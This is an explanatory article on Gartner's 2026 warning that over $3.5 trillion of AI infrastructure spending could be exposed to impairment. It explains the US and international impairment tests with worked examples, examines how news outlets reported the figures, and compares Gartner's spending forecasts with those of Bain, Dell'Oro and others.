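# How Gartner's $3.5 trillion AI write-down warning was received in the AI bubble debate

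## What Gartner published and the terms it used

On 14 October 2026 the research firm Gartner warned that companies might have to write off a large part of what they are spending on the buildings, chips and power equipment that run artificial intelligence. Gartner (2026) said that "if AI providers continue their current pace of capital spending", more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending "could be exposed to impairment ...". An impairment is an accounting finding that an asset is worth less than its value in the owner's books. The owner then writes down the asset's book value, which reduces profit.

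The argument over AI spending was by then about a year old. In October 2025, CIO Dive reported, economists saw investment running ahead of near-term revenue, and people began to fear a bubble, meaning investment that has outgrown any income likely to pay for it. The following month, 45% of respondents to a poll cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Gartner: AI spending >$2 trillion in 2026* (2025) named an AI bubble as the top "tail risk", an unlikely event with severe consequences. Debt was also a worry, and the bank JPMorgan Chase estimated that borrowing would fund up to $7 trillion of AI spending. By August 2026 the chip maker Nvidia had a partnership with Wall Street firms that aimed to raise more than $500 billion, and Gartner's *First Take* (2026) told technology managers to prepare for it. In September the consultancy Bain & Company calculated that annual sales of AI services would have to pass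 $6 trillion by 2031 to pay for the infrastructure. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, placed Gartner in a "growing chorus" with Bain. Earlier in 2026, however, John Lovelock, a Gartner analyst who later co-wrote the October research, told CIO Dive that "there's not a problem with the revenue that's going to flow into AI", though he did expect some AI companies to fail that year.

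### Gartner and its customers

Gartner, based in Stamford, Connecticut, sells research and advice about business technology, mostly by subscription. It also runs conferences and a consulting arm. Gartner reported about 14,000 client enterprises in its annual report for 2024, on contracts that typically last at least twelve months. Clients pay in advance, and Gartner told shareholders that more than 75% of its research contracts for 2025 were multiyear agreements. Daily Research News Online's *Gartner Momentum Slows* (2026) put Gartner's 2025 revenue at $6.5 billion.

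These customers include both buyers and sellers of AI. Many are chief information officers and other executives who buy technology. Others sell it, and Gartner has a practice for them called High Tech Leaders and Providers. Gartner's *Create a Defensible Position in the $4.7T AI Market* (2026) advertises an e-book on "winning the AI vendor race" to technology suppliers under the line "Consolidation is coming. What side of it are you on?" Gartner therefore both forecasts a shake-out among AI companies and sells advice on surviving one. Its stated policy is that its analysts and managers choose their own methods and publishing agenda, free of outside influence. According to Gartner's *Independence and Objectivity*, an internal ombuds office protects employees who come under pressure.

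### The press release and the client report

Gartner issued two documents. The first was a public press release. The South African site IT-Online published its text almost unchanged the next day as *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026), and the news site Posttoday (2026) published a Thai version two weeks later.

The second was a research report for clients. Dina (2026), in *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*, named the report's three authors as Will Sommer, Mark McDonald and John Lovelock. Sommer, a senior director analyst, supplied all the quotations in the release. Hart (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030*, dated the report to 14 October as well and gave its title as "Prepare for AI Market Consolidation: Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion by 2032". That title comes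 from Hart's article, not a Gartner page, but its figure and end date match the release.

If Hart has the title right, the report is mainly about consolidation, with write-downs as the cause, whereas the public headline was about the write-downs. The passages quoted in the press fit this reading. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, quoted the report's advice to "product leaders", the managers who decide what a technology company builds and sells. The analysts warned that even a product team that owns no AI infrastructure may see its suppliers merge, prices swing and the models it depends on disappear, so it should plan for a market with far fewer suppliers by 2030. This advice is meant for people who build on AI and is only indirectly relevant to shareholders.

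Gartner had been predicting consolidation since October 2025, when it announced that the supply of agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, far exceeded demand, and that capital-rich incumbents would buy up the weaker firms (Gartner, 2025). In Fierce Network's *The great agentic AI consolidation is about to begin*, Sommer called consolidation a normal stage in the life of a product, "fundamentally distinct from a bubble", and did not think the market resembled the dot-com years. That forecast concerned companies selling AI products, while the October 2026 forecast also covered the data centres those products run on.

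### The terms

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money a company spends on assets meant to last for years. Buying AI chips is capex, while paying for the electricity to run them is an operating cost.

Gartner attributes this spending to "AI providers", a broad term for companies that sell AI models, AI services or the computing power to run them. Its argument depends on distinguishing three types of provider.

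A *hyperscaler* is a very large cloud company with other sources of income. Amazon, for example, rents out computing power but also has a retail business whose profits can help pay for data centres.

A *neocloud* is a cloud company built to rent out computing power for AI. In June 2026 Enrique Castera, another Gartner analyst, described neoclouds as specialists in AI-optimised infrastructure and high-performance workloads, and said some also promise to keep a customer's data inside a particular country (Gartner, 2026). CoreWeave, a prominent neocloud, had quarterly revenue of $2.6 billion, a net loss of $626 million and debts of $35 billion, according to figures that EconoTimes' *Gartner Sees at Least $4.9 Trillion Gap in AI Revenue* (2026) took from the company's filing for the end of June 2026. Neoclouds mainly sell what Gartner calls *AI-optimised IaaS* (infrastructure as a service), which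 hyperscalers also sell. Customers rent specialised chips, such as graphics processors, instead of buying them.

An *asset-light provider* rents its computing power and owns little of it. For example, a start-up might sell a transcription app for $20 a month and rent the chips behind it by the hour. The start-up books the $20 as AI revenue, and the owner of the chips receives only the rent.

*Return on invested capital*, or ROIC, is yearly operating profit after tax as a share of the money invested. A data centre that cost $100 million and earns $12 million a year after tax has an ROIC of 12%. A *hurdle rate* is the lowest return at which an investor judges a project worth making. Gartner assumes a hurdle rate of 12% for AI infrastructure, so an investor using that rate would turn down a data centre that would return 9%, even though it would make money.

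### The chain of claims

The argument in the release has five steps.

1. AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and a further $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030.
2. To justify that, owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030. The sum covers announced capital spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% ROIC.
3. The enterprise and consumer AI revenue that Gartner can attribute to those data centres will reach no more than $3.6 trillion over the same period. Most "AI-native" providers are asset-light, so less than half of all AI revenue will go to companies that own significant AI infrastructure.
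4. More than $3.5 trillion of spending could therefore be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, and more than $4 trillion of asset value through 2032. On this path the 12% return arrives at the end of 2032 at the earliest.
5. By 2030 cost pressure and the lack of a distinctive business model will force over 80% of neoclouds to "cease independent operations".

Between the third step and the fourth, the release has one sentence of reasoning: a failure to earn a sustainable return on assets that lose value quickly "would almost certainly necessitate write-downs". Gartner published no calculation that leads from $8.5 trillion and $3.6 trillion to $3.5 trillion. Hart, Hong and EconoTimes all printed a figure of $4.9 trillion, which is not in the release. It is $8.5 trillion minus $3.6 trillion and measures missing revenue, while the $3.5 trillion is spending that companies might have to write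 down.

Gartner gave separate reasons for the fifth step. In its view, hyperscalers have income from so many other businesses that they could plausibly carry their AI investments for years, while neoclouds must soon earn a return on AI-optimised IaaS itself. Gartner expects spending on AI-optimised IaaS to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030. In October 2025, Gartner (2025) had projected $37.5 billion for 2026. Sommer said even this fast growth is too slow for most companies that rent out AI computing power to recover their money before a new generation of chips replaces the one they bought.

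Posttoday's version of the release says a neocloud could lose its independence by closing, leaving the market or merging into another company. *Gartner揭万亿AI投资困局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that when Lovelock spoke on 19 October, he expected mergers and takeovers but not large numbers of collapses. He added that nearly every market Gartner follows in the AI race could shrink to two dominant firms.

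### What is public and what only clients can see

Gartner published the five steps, the 12% assumption and the two spending figures for AI-optimised IaaS, but not the model that produced them. The release has no yearly schedule of spending or revenue, so a reader cannot tell how much of the $8.5 trillion falls due early and how much late. It also omits the interest rate behind the financing costs, how long Gartner expects chips and buildings to stay useful, and the rule for deciding which AI revenue belongs to a data centre. The whole forecast depends on providers keeping to their "current pace", which the release defines only through the totals in the first step.

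Such gaps are normal for Gartner, whose public announcements also advertise research that it sells. When Gartner (2026) forecast in May that worldwide AI spending would grow 47% that year, it directed clients to a separate forecast document for details. People without a subscription can generally read only an abstract. The public page for Gartner's *3Q25 High Tech Roundup* (2025), a November 2025 report on "dents in AI's armor", has a three-sentence summary and a contact form.

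Hong reported some of the October model's figures in *Fortune*. Gartner puts worldwide AI capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, about half a trillion more than the release's total, presumably because the period starts a year earlier. It expects yearly spending to approach $2 trillion by 2030, well over 1% of the world's economic output. Hong also reported a forecast of $4.4 trillion in income by 2030 from AI software, services and consumer products combined. Gartner expects companies to book no more than 30% of that against the underlying capital investment.

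## What "exposed to impairment" means, and how the press reported it

Gartner's $3.5 trillion is the value of spending that owners might have to write down, which is not the same as money lost. Much of the coverage conflated four situations that accountants treat separately.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI chips and rents them out. If the chips earn 5% a year, the company makes a profit but misses Gartner's 12% hurdle rate. If rents look so weak that the chips might fail an accounting test, their book value is exposed to impairment. If the chips fail the test, the company takes a write-down. The write-down uses no cash, because the company paid for the chips when it bought them. The company loses cash only when it pays out more than it takes in, and it goes bankrupt when it cannot pay its lenders. It can therefore take a huge write-down and still have plenty of cash, or go bankrupt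 without ever writing down its equipment.

### The accounting tests

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave all report under US accounting rules. Under the relevant standard, ASC 360, a company tests equipment and buildings for impairment only when something suggests that it may not recover their book value. Typical triggers are a sharp fall in an asset's market price, continuing operating losses, or a plan to dispose of the asset well before the end of its expected life.

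The company first adds up the net cash it expects from using the asset and eventually selling it. It relies on its own forecasts, leaves out interest payments and does not discount, so a dollar due in five years counts as much as a dollar today. If the total at least equals the book value, the company writes nothing down. Otherwise, it writes the asset down to its fair value, roughly what a buyer would pay for it now. It cannot reverse that write-down, even if business later improves.

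Companies in the European Union and many other countries follow the international standard, IAS 36. They look for signs of impairment at every reporting date. If they find one, they compare the asset's book value with its *recoverable amount*. This is either the asset's sale price minus selling costs or the present value of the cash the company expects from keeping it, whichever is higher. The company calculates present value by discounting future cash at a rate that reflects market interest rates and the asset's risks. IAS 36 has no undiscounted first step, so a poor return leads to a write-down sooner than it would in the United States. If the asset's prospects recover, the company can reverse the write-down.

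### A worked example

The table shows what happens, at three levels of yearly net cash, to equipment with a book value of $100, five years of life left and no resale value at the end. The example leaves out tax and uses a 12% discount rate for both buyers and accountants.

| Net cash per year | Five-year total | Yearly return | Value at 12% | US write-down | International write-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
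| $28 | $140 | 12.4% | $101 | none | none |
| $21 | $105 | 1.6% | $76 | none | $24 |
| $19 | $95 | −1.7% | $68 | $32 | $32 |

At $21 a year the owner gets back $105, which is more than the book value, so the equipment passes the US test. The return is poor, and an investor who wanted 12% would pay only $76 for the equipment, but the American owner keeps it on the books at $100. At any yearly figure between $20 and about $27.70, the equipment misses the 12% hurdle and the owner writes nothing down. If the cash drops by another $2 a year, to $19, the owner has to write off $32 at once. US accounts can therefore look healthy for a long time and then worsen suddenly.

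An owner reporting under international standards would write down $24 in the middle case. But even under IAS 36, a return below 12% does not by itself cause an impairment, because the company discounts at a market rate rather than the return its investors hoped for. If that rate were 8%, equipment earning $26 a year would be worth about $104 and would pass the impairment test, even though it returns 9.4%.

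The middle row is plausible. After $20 a year of depreciation, the owner has $1 of profit on $100 invested, a 1% return. Gil Luria of the brokerage D.A. Davidson put CoreWeave's return at about 1% and its borrowing cost at about 9%, according to *超八成新云厂商将出局*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At 9% interest, a company that borrowed the whole $100 would need $25.71 a year to pay off the loan in five years, but the equipment brings in $21 a year. Because the US test leaves out interest, the owner could default on its loan while the equipment still passed the test.

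### Why the grouping of assets matters

Companies seldom test a single chip or server for impairment. Under ASC 360, a company groups assets at the lowest level at which their cash flows are largely independent of those from other assets. IAS 36 uses a very similar grouping, the *cash-generating unit*.

A hyperscaler's group may be large, because the same servers can run internet search, advertising, cloud storage and AI models, and the company shifts work among them. Suppose its AI servers have a book value of $100 and bring in $15 a year for five years. Alone they would fail the US test, because the $75 total is less than their book value. Suppose the group also includes older servers with a book value of $100 that bring in $40 a year over the same period. The group would then pass, with $275 expected against a book value of $200, even though the AI servers earn no more than before.

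A neocloud has fewer profitable assets to put in the group. If it rents a whole data centre to a single customer, that site's earnings are easy to identify, and a bad contract may be enough for it to fail the test. Gartner argued that a hyperscaler's other income helps it carry its AI investments. Under the grouping rules, that income can also keep weak AI assets from being written down.

Hyperscalers cannot draw the groups however they like, and auditors check them. But a company that decides to retire chips early can often avoid recording an impairment by shortening their useful life and spreading the remaining cost over fewer years. Its profit still falls, much as it would after a write-down.

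### Does a low return force write-downs?

According to the release, as Gibson reprinted it, failure to achieve "sustainable ROIC" would "almost certainly necessitate write-downs", but Gartner did not define "sustainable". If it means 12%, the claim is wrong for companies that report under US rules, as the $21 example shows. If it means enough to recover the cost of the equipment, the claim nearly restates the accounting test and is right for assets that a company tests individually.

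Gartner's dates are consistent with either reading. If the 12% return comes at the end of 2032, some owners will eventually earn a good return. A building or a power connection finished in 2029 will still be in use by then and could pass every impairment test until then. Chips bought in 2026 may well be scrap by 2032, in which case better returns that year will not help their owner.

Rapid depreciation also leaves less to write down. As a rough example, suppose AI providers spend $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, which matches Gartner's totals, and everything they buy lasts five years. By the end of 2030, ordinary depreciation would have reduced the assets' book value by $3.3 trillion, to about $3.7 trillion. A $3.5 trillion write-down would eliminate nearly all of that, including the value of equipment only a few months old. Buildings last much longer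 than five years, so the remaining book value would be larger, but $3.5 trillion would still be most of it. The figure is therefore much more plausible as the book value of assets that might fail an impairment test than as the loss Gartner expects.

### The figures in the headlines

Gartner left the condition that providers keep spending at their current pace out of its headline and put it in the summary below. Most writers also led with the $3.5 trillion. Bloomberg did so on 15 October, in an article that Dina quoted for The Next Web, and so did Dhruvaraj (2026) in *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*, for the New Indian Express. In China, 东方财富网's *AI投资热潮暗藏风险 Gartner警告逾3.5万亿美元投资恐面临减值* (2026), a short item from the news agency Cailianshe, led with the number too. Louda went further on the Czech site Computertrends, writing in *Investoři do AI mohou do čtyř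 let prodělat biliony dolarů, varuje Gartner* that investors in AI could lose trillions of dollars within four years.

Hong, in *Fortune*, and EconoTimes led with the $4.9 trillion gap between required and expected revenue. Hong's headline called the boom "nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself", which overstates the gap because Gartner's $8.5 trillion revenue requirement includes a 12% return, which an investment doesn't need to pay for itself. Gartner's revenue forecast is $3.4 trillion short of the $7 trillion in capital spending alone, before interest or running costs.

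Other headlines focused on the neoclouds. The Foreign Policy Journal published Scott's (2026) *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030*, and 许 told Chinese readers that more than 80% would be "out". On the Russian site ServerNews, Avdeev's (2026) *Gartner: 80 % неооблаков могут испариться к 2030 году* ("80% of neoclouds may evaporate by 2030") summarised an article from The Register.

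| Article | Leads with | Keeps the "current pace" condition | What happens to most neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | $3.5 trillion | yes | "cease independent operations" |
| Dhruvaraj | $3.5 trillion | yes | "could exit independently" |
| Dina | $3.5 trillion | yes | "lose their independence" |
| 东方财富网 | $3.5 trillion | no | no longer operate independently |
| Louda | "trillions" | yes | end independent business |
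| Hong | nearly $5 trillion | yes | quotes the release |
| Cooter | no figure | no | "cease independent operations" |
| 许 | 80% | no | "out" (headline); merge or leave the market (text) |
| Avdeev | 80% | no | "may evaporate" (headline); leave or join a rival (text) |
| Scott | 80% | no | "collapse"; "cease to exist" |

All three writers who led with the neoclouds left out the condition. It matters because providers can still cut their plans for 2028, which would leave them with less that could lose value in 2030. But the omission is fairly minor, since Gartner itself forecasts that providers will spend the further $6 trillion. Writers misled readers more seriously when they dropped the words "could be exposed".

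### From exposure to loss

Hart dropped "could be exposed to" from the headline, writing that AI infrastructure "Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030". Hong kept "could be exposed to impairment" but explained it as "meaning it would have to be written down", which makes a possible write-down sound required. Hong later used the more accurate term "write-down risk". Dina called the impairment "possible" and explained that impaired assets "can no longer earn back their cost", which is a fair description of the first US test.

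Several writers also mentioned losses. Posttoday joined the Thai words for "loss" and "impairment" in its headline. Dhruvaraj warned of "financial losses" but also explained that a write-down reduces the recorded value of an asset, so readers could tell the two apart. Louda's text was also careful, keeping both the condition and the word for impairment, but its headline was about shareholders, while the write-downs are taken by the companies that own the data centres. Shareholders lose money if the share price falls, which can happen years before a write-down or not at all.

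Cooter, in Network World, concluded that much of the investment "is never going to make a return". Gartner forecast only that revenue through 2030 will not support profitable returns on *all* the planned spending, and it left open a 12% return from the end of 2032. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026), an article about that week's falls in technology shares, could also leave readers thinking that the trouble had already begun. It reported in the present tense that, according to Gartner, demand "is failing to prop up that spending", but Gartner's revenue figures are forecasts.

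### Lost independence and failure

Gartner's phrase "cease independent operations" covers both a neocloud that sells itself to a hyperscaler at a good price and one that closes and leaves its lenders unpaid. The prediction could come true without any bankruptcies, and Lovelock mainly expected mergers and takeovers.

Hart changed the meaning by moving the word "independent". The article's summary states that over 80% of "independent neocloud providers will cease operations", which means the companies close. Scott wrote that they would "collapse" and then "cease to exist", and didn't mention mergers or takeovers. In Dhruvaraj's subheading, neoclouds "could exit independently", which seems to be a garbled version of Gartner's phrase and means almost the opposite. Avdeev and 许 both corrected their headlines in the text, writing that the companies would either leave the market or become part of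 a competitor.

Sommer's interview remarks explain why Gartner expects so few neoclouds to stay independent. Many are trying to add software and services with higher profit margins, which makes them more like the established cloud companies. 东方财富网 reported that he thought only a few would succeed. "All of them want to be the full-stack", he told Bloomberg, in the passage Dina quoted. "They can't all be." By "full-stack" he meant a company that sells everything from the chips up to the software. Those that fail will be left renting out much the same chips as their rivals, though a larger company could still want those chips and the power supply behind them.

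许 wrote that brokers could present the prediction to investors as good news, with strong companies absorbing weak ones and buying their chips at a discount. 许 thought consolidation was more likely to come through write-downs, distressed debt swaps and restructuring advisers, because credit markets were then pricing in a high risk that CoreWeave would default. In that case, 许 added, Gartner's $3.5 trillion of impairment risk might "materialise early". Here the article treats the exposure as a loss whose timing is the only uncertainty. It also moves from discussing neoclouds to citing a figure that covers all kinds of AI providers, including hyperscalers.

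Gartner had forecast in June that neoclouds would hold 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. Scott took this to suggest that traditional cloud providers "would struggle to keep pace", but a 20% share for neoclouds leaves 80% for other providers. 许 explained the two forecasts better, pointing out that a market can grow while the number of companies in it shrinks.

### How much was Gartner's own account

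Six of fourteen articles on the warning relied on Gartner alone: those by Gibson, Dhruvaraj, Louda and Scott, and in Posttoday and 东方财富网. Dina, Hart and Hong added to the press release, but most of what they added came from Gartner's client report or Sommer's interview with Bloomberg. Hong also cited a trade association's estimate that data centres made up nearly 46% of US private office construction in 2025, which shows how much companies are building but doesn't indicate whether the investment will be profitable.

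The other five also cited sources besides Gartner. Kobie cited analysts at Barclays, who had just downgraded three hardware makers, and EconoTimes added a warning from Elon Musk about unused computing power. Cooter compared Gartner's forecast with Bain's and noted that the two "don't cover quite the same ground". Avdeev also cited Bain, the International Monetary Fund's worries about an AI bubble, and McKinsey's 2025 advice that neoclouds should offer more than chip rental. 许 included estimates from Goldman Sachs and D.A. Davidson.

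These were separate judgements about the same industry. Cooter, Avdeev and 许 did not quote anyone who had checked how Gartner reached $3.5 trillion, and a reporter would have had little to check without the client report. The figure appeared in at least five languages within two weeks, but each report was repeating the same Gartner estimate.

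## Gartner's spending figure beside other projections made in 2026

Gartner's argument starts from a forecast of AI providers' spending. Several other firms also published spending forecasts, so outsiders can check Gartner's against them without seeing its model.

Gartner projects spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $6 trillion over the following four years. If growth is steady, those totals imply an increase of about 17% a year, to just under $1.9 trillion in 2030. Hong reported a longer total of $7.5 trillion from 2025, which leaves roughly half a trillion dollars for 2025 and implies that spending about doubles in 2026.

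Gartner's figure of $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030 helps clarify its condition that providers "continue their current pace". The figure implies that spending keeps growing, but much more slowly than in 2026. If providers kept spending $1 trillion a year, they would spend $4 trillion over those four years. If they kept doubling their annual spending, they would spend $2 trillion in 2027 alone.

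### The rival forecasts

The highest yearly figure comes from Dell'Oro Group, a telecoms and data-centre market research firm. On 19 August, the firm nearly doubled its January forecast and said that worldwide data-centre capex would surpass $3 trillion by 2030 (Lagonsin, *Dell'Oro lifts data centre capex forecast on AI demand*, 2026). Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* attributes the change to cloud companies' higher spending plans, an expected increase in electrical capacity, and higher commodity costs.

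"By 2030" could mean the total up to that year or the amount in that year. Dell'Oro must mean the yearly amount. It expects data-centre capex to pass $1 trillion in 2026 alone, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro*, and five years at that level would already total $5 trillion. Fibre Systems reported the January forecast in the same form, as nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.7 trillion by 2030.

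Hart listed Dell'Oro's $3 trillion beside a McKinsey baseline of more than $5 trillion for AI data centres through 2030, without mentioning that Dell'Oro's figure is for a single year and McKinsey's is a cumulative total. If Dell'Oro's yearly figure climbs steadily from $1 trillion to $3 trillion, the five years add up to more than $9 trillion, although McKinsey's forecast looks larger in Hart's comparison.

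McKinsey's baseline also seems to be older than the other forecasts. *Data center demands*, McKinsey's chart of the computing capacity the world will need, comes from an April 2025 article about a "$7 trillion race" to build data centres. The $7 trillion presumably covers all data centres, and the $5 trillion only those for AI. If so, the baseline is about eighteen months older than Gartner's warning and isn't a 2026 projection.

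Hart also cited a projection from S&P Global, a financial data and credit-rating company, that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX would together commit over $1.3 trillion in capital spending "by 2027". This is probably the amount for 2027 alone. Bain estimates that the five companies other than SpaceX could spend $780 billion in 2026. If the $1.3 trillion covered both years, their spending would have to fall by about a third in 2027, and by more once SpaceX's share was subtracted. According to Hart, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte said four large technology companies were on track to spend up to $730 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

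Bain's estimates come from its annual technology report, which Dina summarised in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (2026). Bain expects the world to spend $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion on new data-centre capacity by 2030. It also expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing equipment, to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031.

| Forecast | Amount | What it counts | Whose money | Years | Yearly or cumulative | Spending or required revenue |
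|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, from Hong | $7.5 trillion | AI capex | AI providers worldwide | 2025–2030 | cumulative | spending |
| Gartner, from Hong | nearly $2 trillion | AI capex | AI providers worldwide | 2030 | yearly | spending |
| Dell'Oro Group | over $3 trillion | capex on all data centres | all owners worldwide | 2030 | yearly | spending |
| McKinsey, from Hart | over $5 trillion | AI data centres | all owners | through 2030 | cumulative | spending |
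| S&P Global, from Hart | over $1.3 trillion | all capex | six companies | "by 2027" | probably yearly | spending |
| Deloitte, from Hart | up to $730 billion | AI infrastructure | four companies | 2026 | yearly | spending |
| Bain, from Dina | $5–6.5 trillion | new data-centre capacity | all owners worldwide | by 2030 | cumulative | spending |
| Bain, from Dina | $1.5 trillion | AI infrastructure, with upgrades | whole AI industry | 2031 | yearly | spending |
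| Bain, from Dina | about $6 trillion | AI sales | whole AI industry | 2031 | yearly | required revenue |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion | income from AI data centres | data-centre owners | through 2030 | cumulative | required revenue |

### Which figures can be compared

The forecasts for yearly spending around 2030 are the easiest to compare. Bain expects $1.5 trillion (for 2031), Gartner nearly $2 trillion and Dell'Oro more than $3 trillion. Dell'Oro includes non-AI data centres, so its figure should be the highest, but that can't explain the whole difference from Gartner. Gartner's AI spending figure equals almost all of Dell'Oro's total in 2026 but less than two-thirds of it by 2030, even though Dell'Oro expects AI chips to drive the growth. The most likely explanation is that Gartner expects slower growth. Its forecasts imply about 17% a year, compared with about 30% for Dell'Oro's.

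Gartner projects about $7 trillion in cumulative spending for 2026 through 2030, somewhat above the top of Bain's range. Part of the difference may be new chips for existing buildings, which Bain's estimate for new capacity could leave out. Gartner's projections are therefore higher than one rival's and lower than another's, and nothing in these forecasts suggests that it inflated spending to make the exposure look bigger.

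The company-level estimates suggest that AI spending is highly concentrated. Early in the year, Baron Fung of Dell'Oro put the combined data-centre capex of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at nearly $600 billion, as Business Journal Daily reported. Deloitte's "up to $730 billion" came in July and Bain's $780 billion, which adds Oracle, in September. The three firms don't count the same things, and Bain's figure includes capex unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, five companies may account for up to four-fifths of Gartner's worldwide total for 2026, so whether AI providers keep to their "current pace" depends largely on those companies' decisions.

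Other pairs cannot be compared directly. S&P Global's figure covers everything six companies buy, including SpaceX's rockets, while Gartner's covers only AI spending but includes every provider. McKinsey's $5 trillion and Gartner's $7.5 trillion are estimates of nearly the same thing made at different times, so the difference mostly shows how far expectations rose after April 2025. None of the spending figures can be subtracted from Bain's $6 trillion, which is revenue.

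Bain's $6 trillion figure is easy to misread because Gartner expects providers to spend the same amount from 2027 through 2030. Bain's headline, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), also attaches the figure to the buildout, although the report says that "USD 6 trillion in annual revenue" would be required, in a passage quoted in Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*. Open Magazine pointed out that Bain was describing what the industry would need, not forecasting that it would earn that much.

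### Bain's revenue gap

Bain assumes that an industry can sustain capex of about 25% of its revenue, roughly the proportion at cloud companies, so spending of $1.5 trillion a year needs revenue of $6 trillion a year. Hart wrote that revenue would have to "exceed" this amount, but Dina and Open Magazine both gave the required revenue as about $6 trillion.

The result depends heavily on Bain's assumption that capex is 25% of revenue. If AI companies could sustain capex at 40% of revenue, they would need $3.75 trillion in revenue. Bain took the 25% from established cloud businesses, and an industry that is still building out may run well above it for years if investors are willing to wait.

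Bain expects existing kinds of AI products to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Consumers would supply $200 billion to $400 billion of this through subscriptions and advertising, and businesses the other $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion by paying for AI in software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. The total would fall $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion a year short of the $6 trillion, though Hart reported only the $4.2 trillion figure.

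Bain named several ways to fill the revenue gap. Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search could add $100 billion to $200 billion or more, and self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation about $400 billion. "Physical AI", by which Bain means robots, simulations and digital models of real equipment, could be worth $900 billion if it cut research and manufacturing costs by 10%. Even if all of these arrived on time, they would bring in about $1.5 trillion. About $2.7 trillion a year would still have to come from products that do not exist yet, and Bain suggested drug discovery, mental health support and new materials as possible areas. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, said companies were building AI infrastructure well ahead of demand.

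Bain had made the same calculation a year earlier with much smaller numbers. It then expected capex of $500 billion a year, which at the same ratio of capex to revenue required $2 trillion of revenue. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) put the shortfall in 2030 at $800 billion, even after counting the money companies would save by using AI. In twelve months the required revenue tripled and the shortfall grew more than fivefold, mainly because Bain raised its spending forecast while the revenue it could identify grew much less. Moving the target year from 2030 to 2031 explains little of the change.

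Bain's requirement is far stricter than Gartner's. Applying the 25% rule to Gartner's own forecast of nearly $2 trillion of spending in 2030 would require almost $8 trillion of revenue that year alone, close to the $8.5 trillion Gartner required for the whole period. Bain's $6 trillion is the income of the entire AI industry, including companies that own no data centres, and most of it would pay for staff, electricity and everything else besides capex. Gartner counts only what data-centre owners must earn to cover their investment.

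Both firms nonetheless project a large revenue shortfall. Gartner expects revenue to be 42% of what it thinks owners need, and Bain expects 20% to 30%. This agreement lends some support to Gartner's view that revenue will fall short, but not to its $3.5 trillion write-down figure, because Bain did not estimate write-downs.

### Gartner's larger "AI spending" forecasts

Gartner also forecasts what it calls AI spending, and these figures are much larger than its capex figures. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) expected AI spending of nearly $1.5 trillion that year and over $2 trillion in 2026. In January, Gartner (2026) put the 2026 total at $2.52 trillion, and in May it raised that to $2.59 trillion. Gartner's *The New AI Challenge Isn’t Adoption. It’s AI Spend* (2026), published in August, forecasts $5.6 trillion by 2030.

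These totals cover nearly all AI-related purchases. Of the $2.59 trillion for 2026, services account for $586 billion, software for $453 billion, and cybersecurity, AI models, development platforms and data for a combined $125 billion. Gartner therefore counts spending that doesn't go towards data centres, such as the fees a bank pays consultants to install a chatbot.

The remaining $1.43 trillion is "AI infrastructure", a category much broader than capex. It includes AI-optimised IaaS, the rent that customers pay for computing power, which is revenue rather than capex for the company that owns the chips. Gartner also includes devices, and publishes no breakdown showing whether it removes overlaps. If it doesn't, a single chip could be counted when Nvidia sells it, again as part of a server and a third time in the rent. The October research puts AI providers' infrastructure spending at nearly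 $1 trillion in 2026, so at least $400 billion of the May figure must be something other than their capex.

Much of the spending in Gartner's May forecast is the build-out itself. When Microsoft buys servers, Gartner records AI spending, and Microsoft records a cost it still has to earn back. Confusing the two series would make Gartner's warning look absurd, because the forecast adds up to $6.1 trillion for 2026 and 2027 alone, which would make $8.5 trillion by 2030 seem easy to reach.

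Between January and May, Gartner added $68 billion to its forecast for 2026, of which $65 billion was for infrastructure. Five months before the warning, then, it already expected more spending on infrastructure but hardly any more on the software and services that would help pay for it. Lovelock still expected businesses to catch up, saying they had "yet to really flex their spending potential" and calling 2026 the turning point.

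### Whether providers can spend this much

Gartner calculates the revenue required to cover "announced capital spending", a phrase that makes the plans sound firmer than they are. Companies usually give investors a capex figure for the current year and sometimes an indication for the next. Most of the spending for 2029 and 2030 must therefore be Gartner's own projection, which could turn out too high if power, chips or finance are in short supply.

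Power is the most obvious obstacle. The industry measures data-centre capacity in gigawatts, the amount of electricity that sites can draw at once. Bain's $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion would pay for nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030, or about $33 billion to $43 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Gartner's $7 trillion for 2026 through 2030 would buy 160 to 210 gigawatts. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, the property services company JLL expects the world to add only about 100 gigawatts over those years, and even that would require new energy technology to relieve the grids. Those 100 gigawatts would cost $3.3 trillion to $4.3 trillion, about 47% to 61% of Gartner's total.

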